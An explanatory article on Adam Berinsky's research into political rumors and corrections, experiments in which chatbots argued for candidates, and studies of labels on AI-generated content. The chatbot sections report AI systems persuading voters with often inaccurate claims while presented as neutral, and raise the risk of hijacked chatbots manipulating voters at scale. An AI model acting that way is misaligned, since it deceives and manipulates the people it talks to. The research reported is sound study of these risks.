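# Adam Berinsky on generative AI, misinformation and elections

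## What did Berinsky's research on political rumors find?

Adam Berinsky is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directs the Political Experiments Research Lab. He studies public opinion with surveys and experiments. According to MIT News' *When rumors take flight*, he became one of the first political scientists to run systematic experiments on misinformation around 2010. His book *Political Rumors: Why We Accept Misinformation and How to Fight It* came out in 2023. Since then he has also commented on whether generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) will worsen misinformation and sway elections.

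Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them intends to deceive anyone. Berinsky prefers the term political rumor, which means an unsupported political claim, often somewhat conspiratorial, that spreads from person to person. A correction is a message telling people that a claim they may have heard is false. Researchers test corrections in experiments. Preregistered experiments are more trustworthy because the researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which stops them from searching afterwards for only the results that suit them.

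### Believers, disbelievers and the uncertain

Berinsky divides people into four groups by how they deal with a rumor, and he compares the rumor's spread to ripples from a pebble dropped in a pond. Creators drop the pebble. The ripples reach the believers first, then the uncertain, and die out among the disbelievers. He says little about what drives the creators because he studies the mass public.

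Many people are uncertain about political rumors, answering "not sure" when a pollster asks about them. In slides for a Washington talk, Berinsky (2018) listed survey answers on nine rumors, and the "not sure" share ranged from 17% to 45%. It was highest for the claim that Republicans stole the 2004 presidential election through fraud in Ohio, which 16% accepted and 39% rejected. Berinsky has asked people who were unsure what they had heard, and their answers came down to "where there's smoke, there's fire," he recalled in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former RSF Visiting Scholar Adam Berinsky Discusses His Book*.

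Berinsky began the project more interested in people who believe rumors, but became more interested in those who are unsure. Believers rarely change their minds, so most of the people a correction persuades were previously uncertain. He also thinks widespread doubt is itself harmful. If a large part of the public is "not sure" whether an election was stolen, that is bad for democracy even if few people accept the claim outright. In his experiments, he therefore counts only a definite rejection of the rumor as success.

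Berinsky found that belief in political rumors depends mainly on a combination of partisanship and a general taste for conspiratorial stories. Most Republicans with no leaning toward fanciful stories did not conclude that Barack Obama was born abroad, and most conspiratorially minded people favor the rumors that hurt the other party. Thomas Wood, a political scientist at Ohio State University who reviewed the book, lists two other traits associated with belief in either party: political disengagement, which Berinsky measured by distrust of elected officials, and dogmatism, a preference for certainty over indecision. These correlations don't establish that either trait causes belief.

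Berinsky found that few people believe many political rumors. In a 2010 survey about seven rumors, the average respondent accepted 1.8 of them and only 5% accepted four or more. "There are a lot of people who believe some crazy things," he said in MIT News' *Rumors have it*. He also tested whether respondents meant their answers, since a Republican might call Obama a foreigner just to insult him. In one test, respondents who endorsed the rumor faced about five more minutes of questions before they could collect their reward, while the others could finish at once. From this and similar tests, he concluded that most answers are sincere, though some are not.

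Knowing more about politics helps people reject rumors, but the effect differs by party. Better-informed Democrats rejected more rumors about both parties, while better-informed Republicans rejected more rumors about Republicans but not about Democrats. Berinsky blames the politicians these Republicans listened to, many of whom had kept the rumors about Democrats alive by "just asking questions."

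### The death panels experiments

His best-known experiments concern a rumor from the summer of 2009. Sarah Palin, the former vice-presidential candidate, wrote on Facebook that under Obama's health care plan her parents or her baby with Down syndrome would have to stand before a "death panel" of bureaucrats. The plan would have paid doctors to counsel patients about end-of-life options, but it included no such panel. That August, 30% of Americans told pollsters they thought the rumor was true. In July 2010, after the plan had become law as the Affordable Care Act, 33% did.

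In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), Berinsky reports what happened when he tried to correct it. In May 2010 he surveyed 1,701 American adults online and assigned them at random to five groups:

- The control group read nothing.
- The second group read a news story in which opponents of the law warned of death panels.
- The third read the same story plus a neutral correction: a description of the real provisions, with supporting quotes from the American Medical Association and AARP, the lobby for older Americans.
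- The fourth read all of that plus a quote debunking the rumor from Senator John Isakson, a Republican who had helped draft the end-of-life provisions.
- The fifth read the same material as the fourth, but with the last quote coming from Representative Earl Blumenauer, a Democrat who had also helped draft them.

Isakson was what Berinsky calls an unlikely source, someone who corrects a rumor against his own political interest. The theory is that listeners find a Republican who defends a Democratic law more credible than a Democrat who does, because the Republican's most likely reason for defending it is that the rumor is false.

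Everyone then said whether they thought the law required elderly patients to meet government officials to discuss options "including euthanasia." About a week later, Berinsky re-interviewed 699 of them. The table shows the share who rejected the rumor, based on results in Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform*.

| What people read | Full sample | Attentive respondents | Re-interviewed group, at first | Same group, a week later |
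|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 50% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Rumor only | 45% | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Rumor and neutral correction | 57% | 60% | 58% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 68% | 58% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 61% | 53% |

Berinsky usually says that neutral corrections did little and the Republican's correction did a good deal. In his October 2024 lecture at MIT, he said Republican corrections raised the share of people accepting the facts by about 10 percentage points, according to MIT News' *Misinformation is all around. How can we combat it?* The table supports a figure of that size, showing gains over the control group of 8 points in the full sample and 12 among attentive respondents.

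The evidence that the messenger matters is weaker. In the full sample, all three corrections did about equally well, and the neutral one beat the control group by 7 points. The Republican correction did better than the others only among attentive respondents, the 55% who passed two questions designed to catch people rushing through the survey. Looking at this group makes sense because the versions differ only in a single quote at the end of the story, which a skimmer would miss. But even among attentive respondents, the difference between the Republican and Democratic corrections (69% against 60%), which isolates the effect of the speaker's party, is not statistically significant (p = 0.147). Berinsky mentions no preregistration in the article, so readers cannot check whether he chose to focus on the attentive group in advance. The unlikely-source effect is plausible, and its direction was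 the same among Republicans and Democrats, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

The results are firmer on whose views changed. In the full sample, 17% of the control group accepted the rumor, as did 19% or 20% of the people who read a correction, so the corrections hardly changed the share of believers. The "not sure" share fell from 33% to about 25%, which is why Berinsky puts so much emphasis on people who are uncertain.

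Having party allies correct a rumor could further reduce support for the policy they are defending. Among attentive respondents, support for the law itself was 51% in the control group, 42% among those who read only the rumor, and 37% among those who also read the Democrat's correction, the lowest of any group.

The effects then faded. After a week, 58% of people who had read the Republican's correction rejected the rumor, compared with 57% of people who had read nothing. The rumor's own effect lasted longer. Among people who had read it without a correction, the share who rejected it stayed at 43%. Berinsky's formal tests of the decline were only suggestive, so the exact rate of fading is uncertain.

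### Does debunking a rumor spread it?

Drawing on psychology, Berinsky also worried that a correction that restates a rumor might lead people to believe it later. Repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people tend to treat claims that are easy to process as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this ease "fluency." In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people who read a government flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine could tell the two apart right afterwards, but half an hour later they were more likely to mistake myths for facts than facts for myths.

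He tested this in October and November 2010 on 1,000 people, 837 of whom answered both times. Some read only the rumor, some read only Isakson's account of what the law did, and some read both. Those who had seen the rumor then took what looked like a memory test. Half answered one harmless question. The other half also had to identify who had said two quotes that restated the rumor, which made them read it again.

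Rereading the rumor did seem to strengthen it when people had not read a correction. Among them, 42% of those who reread the rumor rejected it, compared with 54% of those who did not, a difference significant only at the loose 10% level. Among people who had also read the correction, the figures were 58% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Slightly more people rejected the rumor after a correction that repeated it than after one that left it out (60% to 54%), the opposite of what we would expect if debunking a rumor spread it. That difference was not significant either, and a month later the figures were 55% and 53%.

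There was modest evidence that repeating a rumor helps it, and even weaker evidence that repeating it in a correction does harm. The publicity in 2015 went further than this evidence. MIT's news office announced that trying to correct political myths "may only entrench them further," and Berinsky told the office that corrections "in some cases can even make the problem worse."

The field has since moved away from that view, and he mostly has too. In a 2020 review chapter, *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Chloe Wittenberg and Berinsky write that a correction might backfire because repetition makes a rumor more familiar, or because the correction offends people's politics and they defend their belief more firmly. They report that later researchers looked for the defensive reaction across many divisive issues and found little sign of it. By the time of the book, in Wood's reading, Berinsky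 "largely disclaims" the idea that corrections commonly backfire. The one exception is an experiment about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, where the most conservative respondents may have reacted defensively, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. In the book, he still holds the narrower claim that hearing a rumor repeatedly makes it more believable. He also still warned in the 2024 lecture that a correction may backfire, according to attendee Crystal Lee's notes in *Adam Berinsky on misinformation and what to do about it*.

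### What the critics said

In December 2024 the journal *Perspectives on Politics* published a set of reviews as *A Discussion of Adam Berinsky's Political Rumors* (2024). Most were warm, but several reviewers raised the same practical problem. Unlikely sources persuade because they are rare, and they are rare because speaking up is politically risky. Matthew Motta cites Mitt Romney and Liz Cheney, Republicans who rejected the stolen-election claims of 2020, and notes that such people risk losing office or standing in their party, and with it their value as messengers. Bethany Albertson adds that surprising sources are now seen as disloyal when they correct some rumors. Berinsky's own count of television news also shows how rare such corrections are, with only 10% of the 52 evening news stories that mentioned death panels between 2009 and 2012 including one from a Republican.

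Wood makes a more damaging point almost in passing. In the book's later experiments, on the role of political elites, the party of the person making the correction made no difference to how accurate people's beliefs were. Together with the weak contrast in the 2010 data, this suggests that using an unlikely source works in some settings but not in others.

Hugo Leal (2024) criticizes the framework, arguing that "rumor" blurs the difference between honest error and deliberate deception, that the book covers only the United States, and that ripples in a pond are a poor model of social media, where networks and algorithms can amplify a claim as it spreads. Wittenberg and Berinsky had partly answered the first objection in 2020, when they defined misinformation without reference to intent because it is very hard to prove what someone spreading a falsehood intended. The objection about social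 media seems strongest to me, since most of the book's data predate 2019 and its experiments measure how individuals react to a story, not how it reached them.

Berinsky concedes that the effects are small. "We can move people's views a couple of percentage points," he told MIT News when the book appeared, and he hoped that several measures together might move them five or six. He told the Russell Sage Foundation that unlikely sources do not always work, that his own later studies gave mixed results, and that Cheney's party had forced her out of Congress. His answer is to combine imperfect remedies like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one covers the holes in another. He thinks the lasting fix would be for politicians to spread less misinformation.

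### From rumors to AI

Three of these findings bear on AI. The first is that belief depends heavily on a person's disposition and party, which suggests that making a fake more polished may add less than people fear. This is an inference, because Berinsky's death panels experiments varied the corrections, the speakers and the amount of repetition, but not the polish of the rumor. The second is that the messenger matters, at least sometimes, so the effect of machine-written text can depend on who people think is speaking. The third is that effects are small and fade. But in 2010 the corrections faded while the rumor held steady, and software that makes repetition easy could help rumors more than the truth.

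Berinsky has not used these results to make an argument or forecast about AI in his public remarks on the book. "I'm not a huge fan of arguing that technology changes everything," he said in the 2024 lecture, according to MIT News, but he was talking about how rumors spread on social media. When an audience member asked about AI, he compared it with earlier tools for faking pictures and mentioned a project on using AI against misinformation.

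## Does he think AI will sway voters and decide elections?

Berinsky thinks that AI can sway voters in an experiment, but that nobody has yet found a way to make it decide an election. He has commented separately on fake content and on chatbots built on large language models.

Berinsky told the Boston Globe reporter Aidan Ryan that AI isn't "necessarily" going to make misinformation more persuasive, "but it's easier to create." On this view, anyone can now produce more false material at less cost, but a given piece may convince no more people than it did before. MIT News lists the interview without a date, so it is unclear whether he said this before or after the experiments described below.

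Berinsky played down the power of technology in his 2024 lecture but said it "changes certain things," including how rumors spread, MIT News reported. AI could help rumors spread by making them easier to produce and repeat, even if no single version is more convincing, but he has not made that argument himself.

### The chatbot experiments

Berinsky's own evidence on AI's persuasive power comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published in December 2025. He shares its conclusions with seven co-authors.

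In the main experiment, 2,306 Americans rated their preference before the 2024 presidential election on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each person picked the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them and wrote a little about it. The researchers gave those answers to a chatbot and randomly assigned it to argue for Harris or Trump. They told it to be respectful and stick to facts, and it could search the web. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, people rated their preference again.

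The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The table shows the main results from Lin and colleagues. The Canadian and Polish figures cover only chatbots that had the standard instructions.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Difference on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Trump against pro-Harris chatbot | 2.9 |
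| Canadian federal election | 1,530 in all | Pro-Poilievre against pro-Carney chatbot | 10.0 |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 in all | Pro-Nawrocki against pro-Trzaskowski chatbot | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts, people without strong views | 193 | "Vote yes" against "vote no" chatbot | 22.7 |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | "Vote yes" against control chatbot | 14.8 |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | "Vote no" against control chatbot | 5.6 |

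The first four rows compare people whom chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so each chatbot accounts for only part of the difference. If the two chatbots in Massachusetts were equally effective, each accounts for about 11 of the 22.7 points, which is less than the 14.8 points among strong opponents.

Press accounts of the US result split the sample by which candidate people favored, and they disagree about which group moved further. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that Trump supporters moved 3.9 points toward Harris and Harris supporters moved 1.5 points toward Trump. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports that Harris supporters moved further. The difference of 2.9 points for the whole sample is the safer figure. It was roughly 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 2 when it was about personality.

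In the US, the chatbots also made a candidate's existing supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote. They had no clear effect of this kind in Canada.

The effects may have been so much smaller in the US because presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and people hold strong opinions about Trump in particular, as one of *Nature*'s anonymous referees noted in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. That explanation fits the results, although the countries differed in other ways too.

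### Do chatbots beat campaign ads?

Lin and colleagues conclude that these effects are larger than those of typical video ads, but they took their ad figures from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. In their *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

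A Yale-based team made more direct comparisons in two studies and got different results. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 10,400 people and found that chatbots were no more persuasive than videos of human advocates, including real campaign ads. The experiments used two versions of Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 and early 2025.

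The team then tested newer models in August 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an adjusted estimate of 5.9 for an ad from the earlier study. This is stronger evidence that chatbots can persuade people more than ads do than the study Berinsky co-wrote. But people spent much more time with the chatbots, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards.

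### How much of the effect lasts?

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. They estimated that people whose preferences had moved right after the chat kept 34% of that change on average. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%.

A simpler test compares people who had talked to the Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the Trump chatbot. By then the difference in their candidate preferences was 26% of its original size and no longer statistically significant. The researchers argue that this test had too little power to detect an effect that had shrunk, and their simulations support this. Still, "a third" is an estimate from a correlation, and the direct comparison can't rule out that the effect had disappeared. The effect of Berinsky's corrections of the death panels rumor had also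 faded, within a week.

### Facts, true and false

Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from factual claims. When the researchers told the chatbots to argue without facts or evidence, the difference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Personalization mattered much less. Removing it in Poland cut the effect by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. But the advantage of facts may depend on the model. When Chen, Kalla and Le told chatbots to focus on information, Claude and Grok became more persuasive, while OpenAI's GPT models became less persuasive.

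The claims were often wrong. Lin and colleagues had an AI model from Perplexity rate the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. Messages on both sides contained errors, such as a pro-Harris message that said she supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped. Chatbots for the right-wing candidate also scored lower in the other two countries, but under the standard instructions the differences were only 2 to 3 points in Canada and about 6 in Poland. Vargiu and Nai's description of right-wing claims as "substantially more inaccurate" in every country is too strong for Canada.

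The scores also mix false statements with opinions, so they are not a count of lies. The rating model gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency, partly because it was "subjective." The scores are still useful, because the model agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a set of 207 news articles.

Berinsky told the Globe that AI may not make false content more persuasive. These results mostly concern a different question, because the experiments tested conversation without comparing true messages with false ones. Berinsky's co-author David Rand told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." But the two questions overlap. Vargiu and Nai describe a related study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants, in which the settings that made chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot that persuades people by making many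 factual claims will probably spread some false ones too.

### The delivery problem

In April 2026 Thomas Edsall of The New York Times asked Berinsky about the results for a column on AI in political campaigns. Berinsky said that in a controlled conversation, AI could shift attitudes more than traditional ads do, "which is new." But he was skeptical of the alarm. He said worry about AI in politics is "often anxiety about persuasion itself, displaced onto a new technology," as Daniel reported in *Political campaigns have no idea what's about to hit them* (2026), an MIT notice about the column.

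Berinsky told Edsall that people had made similar predictions about television, direct mail, cable news, social media and microtargeting (aiming messages at narrow groups of voters). He thinks each "arrived smaller than advertised" because people overestimate how easily voters change their minds. In a passage reproduced in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*, he said that going from a lab result to a decided election "still has to clear the delivery problem — and nobody has." The delivery problem is the gap between persuading people in a study and reaching enough voters to change an election.

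A made-up example shows how large that gap can be. Suppose 5% of Trump supporters chat with a Harris campaign's bot, each moves 3.9 points, and a third of the change lasts. The average lasting shift among all Trump supporters is then 3.9 × 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.07 points on a 100-point scale.

A shift in those points may not change a vote. Someone who moves from 100 to 98 still prefers Trump, as one of the referees pointed out, while someone who moves from 51 to 49 may switch. Lin and colleagues therefore also looked at whom people said they would vote for. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. If a campaign's chatbot reached 5% of all voters and half of a 2.1-point gain lasted, the campaign would win about 5 extra votes per 10,000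 voters. That would matter only in a very close race, and the other side could run a chatbot too. These figures are also based on stated intentions, since nobody checked how participants voted.

The experiments probably overstate the chatbots' persuasiveness in other ways too. A referee noted that people who choose to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Voters might also be more guarded with a chatbot that they knew belonged to a campaign. A *Nature* press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the researchers told the Americans that it was "neutral and non-judgemental" and explained its real instructions only afterwards.

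### What it costs to reach a voter

In a study that tried to estimate the cost of delivery, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ads. The study first appeared in 2025 and later came out in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on two very uneven assumptions.

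For ads, they started with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points in the lab and assumed that only 1% of it would carry over to the real world. At $50 per thousand views, each persuaded voter then costs $100. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole lab effect would carry over. They acknowledge both assumptions, but the headline comparison is still weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

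Their attempts to recruit people are more informative. They ran ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, fewer than 1% sent it at least two messages. The researchers calculated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least that length and 57,000 votes. Recruiting through the paid survey site Prolific was cheaper per vote, but the site had only about 110,000 active US users, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes.

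This supports Berinsky's caution. Each conversation cost about five cents to run, so talking to a million voters would cost only $50,000 if they all took part. AI has made political argument very cheap, as he said of misinformation, without making people want to listen to it.

### Are the fears overblown?

The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay go further than Berinsky. In *Generative AI and elections*, they call current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence," and they make the full argument in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They conclude that the widespread, effective AI manipulation predicted for the 2023 and 2024 elections did not occur, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more.

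They rely heavily on research showing that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet when other researchers pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had only small effects on turnout.

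The finding on campaign contact is especially relevant to chatbots because it includes personal contact. Human canvassers can also answer objections and adapt to each person, so a chatbot's ability to do the same doesn't guarantee that it will change votes. But canvassers are expensive and hard to train, while a campaign can run any number of identical chatbots day and night. Chatbots could therefore make it worthwhile for campaigns to pursue small effects that were too expensive to produce on a large scale.

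Some campaign professionals expect AI to sway voters and decide elections. Joe Trippi, who managed Howard Dean's 2004 presidential campaign, told Edsall that no campaign or party would pass up AI's power to manipulate. He also expects AI to pinpoint the voters most susceptible to an attack. Trippi knows how campaigns behave, but their eagerness to use AI doesn't prove that it works. Their heavy spending on ads with little measurable effect suggests that they often pay for methods that don't persuade voters.

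Simon and Altay's evidence is also limited to elections up to 2024, which came before the newer models that beat ads in the Yale team's tests, so it can't settle whether later elections will go the same way.

### Voters who seek out chatbots themselves

Reaching voters may be less of a problem if they start the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT and its main rivals had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate has the better health care plan is already giving it the attention that was hard to get with the Meta ads. Such people may also be easier to persuade. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

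This doesn't solve the problem for an ordinary campaign, which can't decide what ChatGPT tells its users. The company that runs the chatbot would have that power, as would anyone who managed to interfere with it. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that as people come to rely on AI for advice about elections, malicious actors who gained control of these systems could persuade voters on a massive scale.

A general-purpose chatbot may also not promote any candidate. Lin and colleagues instructed theirs to promote one, so their results show what a company or an intruder could attempt, but not much about what happens when a voter asks an ordinary chatbot a routine question.

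## Would labels on AI-generated content help?

Labels help a little. In experiments, people believe a misleading AI image somewhat less when it carries a warning label. But labels make people doubt true posts, and they can make unlabeled images look more trustworthy. Most of the AI-made political ads that researchers found in 2026 had no disclosure.

Berinsky has co-written a policy brief on labels and a paper reporting two experiments, so the conclusions in both are his and his co-authors'. He does not appear to have discussed labels in his press comments on AI. His closest remark is about trust in AI generally. He told the Washington Post that if he doesn't trust AI, "I'm not going to trust the outputs in the first place," according to MIT Political Science's *Prof. Adam Berinsky quoted in article on AI in the Washington Post*.

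### What is a label for?

Lawmakers and technology companies were already promising labels when the policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) came out in November 2023. It advises them to decide first what the labels should achieve. A process-based label describes how someone made the content, for example "AI-generated." A harm-based label warns that content may mislead people, whatever tools its creator used.

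These two kinds of label often apply to different content. A process-based label would apply to a family photo if someone used AI to remove strangers from the background, although the picture does no harm. It would not apply if someone posted a genuine photo of an old flood and claimed it showed yesterday's storm, because that post is misleading but nobody used AI.

In 2024, users complained when Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on photos after minor edits such as extending a background. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" (Leibowicz, 2024, *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*).

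Wittenberg and colleagues still see reasons to prefer process-based labels. It can be easier to establish how someone made an image than whether its message is true, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral label more readily. But the choice of label affects the rest of the system. The brief suggests that platforms might reduce the reach of posts with harm-based labels but not of those with process-based labels.

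The wording of a label matters too. Rand and other researchers asked more than 5,100 people in five countries which kinds of content various terms described. Eastwood writes in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* that people linked "AI generated" with content made using AI, and "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" changed what people thought the word covered.

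Labeling also requires someone to identify which content is AI-generated. Many platforms ask creators to declare their use of AI, but people who want to deceive are the least likely to do so. Detection software makes mistakes, and creators can design fakes to evade it. A third method attaches a cryptographic record of a file's origin at the time of creation. The record is harder to tamper with, but the method only works well if most companies adopt the same standard.

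### How much do labels reduce belief?

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the same group (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) also tested labels on real-world AI images, in two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. One post suggested that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

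The control group saw the post without a label, and everyone else saw it with a small banner under the image. In October the banner read "AI-Generated," "Artificial," "Manipulated" or "False," with a short explanation. In December some labels described the image as AI-generated or, more vaguely, as edited or digitally altered. Others warned that the image could mislead people, and some did both.

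People first said how likely they were to share the post or engage with it in other ways. After some unrelated tasks, they said how much they believed the claim.

Every label reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (SD) in October and 0.25 in December. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so a drop of 0.21 is small compared with ordinary differences between people. The table shows the effects of five labels from Wittenberg and colleagues. The last column shows the percentile to which each label would move a middling viewer, who starts at the 50th, among people who saw the post without a label. It assumes that beliefs roughly follow a bell curve.

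| Label | Experiment | Change in belief | Middling viewer moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October | −0.14 SD | 44th percentile |
| "False" | October | −0.23 SD | 41st percentile |
| "Manipulated" | October | −0.27 SD | 39th percentile |
| "Misleading" and "Altered" | December | −0.28 SD | 39th percentile |
| "Misleading" and "AI-Generated" | December | −0.34 SD | 37th percentile |

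The figures for the combined label and for "AI-Generated" alone come from different experiments, so the more than twofold difference between them overstates how much the warning added. The paper's other estimates imply that "AI-Generated" alone lowered belief by about 0.23 SD in December, which means that adding the warning increased the effect by roughly half.

The effects on sharing were weaker. "AI-Generated" alone lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 SD in October and 0.07 SD in December, and both differences could be due to chance. The other three labels tested in October did reduce it. In December the effects on engagement tended to be smaller, and many were not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. So the evidence that harm-based labels are better at discouraging sharing comes mainly from one experiment.

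### What the experiments leave open

Wittenberg and colleagues list several limits of their study. It recorded what participants said they would share, not what they actually shared. Participants saw one post on its own, but on social media a small banner competes with everything else on the screen, and some participants said they had missed it even in the survey. The researchers also measured belief only once, soon after people saw the post, so nobody knows whether the effect fades as fast as the effect of Berinsky's death panels corrections did.

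The public was also new to generative AI in 2023 and may react differently now. For ethical reasons, the researchers left out images they thought might be especially persuasive or harmful, which are the fakes that labels most need to work on.

Berinsky and Rand had received research funding from Google, and Rand had also received some from Meta. Wittenberg joined Meta after doing the research. They disclosed this in the paper, and MIT programs funded the study. Both companies have an interest in how regulators treat labels, but the researchers had preregistered their analysis, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the results.

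The most important gap is that every post in the experiments was misleading, so the results don't show whether the labels made people better at spotting falsehoods or made them doubt everything.

### Do labels discredit true posts?

Later experiments suggest that labels do make people doubt true posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

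Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2026). A label on an AI image reduced belief in the accompanying claim, whether the claim was false or accurate. People seem to treat a label on the picture as a judgment on the story, although an accurate report can have an AI illustration.

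The loss of trust can be small. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. A label attributing it to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the effect may shrink as AI becomes more familiar, although the experiment didn't follow anyone over time. Because the sample was random, this result is easier to apply to the wider public than results from volunteer panels.

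In China, Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang had 433 people rate posts about food safety and disease. Labels lowered trust in the true posts and raised it in the false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Labels with that effect would be worse than no labels, but the study is small and its finding about false posts conflicts with the experiments on images.

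Technology companies may have seen similar problems in their own research. Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a March 2024 workshop where some industry participants said most labels they had tested did more harm than good. She calls on companies to publish more of this research because they can observe real users, which academics mostly can't do.

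People also mistake real photographs for AI images when there is no label. In an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) paired a news article with either a genuine news agency photo or a matching AI image. Many people who saw the genuine photo believed it was synthetic, and labels did little to correct this mistake. Those who made it thought less of the news outlet.

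### Do unlabeled images look more real?

No platform can label every AI image. If people learn to expect labels, they may assume that an image without one is genuine. In the 2023 brief, Wittenberg and colleagues called this possibility the "implied authenticity effect". They drew an analogy with earlier research in which fact-checking warnings on some headlines made the others seem more credible. They did not test the effect in their own experiments.

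In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested labels with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI images, and judged whether the events had really happened. One group saw no labels. For the others, the researchers labeled three of the AI images, chosen at random, as either "AI-generated" or "Misleading."

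The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by 0.27 to 0.28 SD and raised that of unlabeled images by 0.057 SD. The two wordings worked equally well, but this is weak evidence on whether process-based and harm-based labels differ, because the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI.

The side effect is harmful only when the unlabeled image is fake, since more trust in real photographs is a benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived authenticity rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, though the smaller rise could be chance. The study was too small to establish whether the two increases really differ.

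These figures allow a rough estimate of when labels would backfire. A label lowered the perceived authenticity of a fake by about 0.09 on the same scale. If each unlabeled fake gains 0.011, a platform would have to miss about eight fakes for every one it labeled before total belief in fakes went up. If the gain is instead 0.019, the average for all unlabeled images, it would have to miss about five. But the researchers labeled half of the AI images, and the side effect might be weaker or stronger on a platform that labels far fewer.

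Two of the studies in which labels discredited true posts also found an implied authenticity effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labeling only some content made the unlabeled content seem more authentic. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, people were more likely to accept unlabeled content even when it was false, according to a summary by CISPA, a German research center. The effect therefore seems real, though probably much smaller than the direct effect of a label.

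### Labels on written arguments

A label seems to have much less effect on a persuasive argument than on a fake image. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

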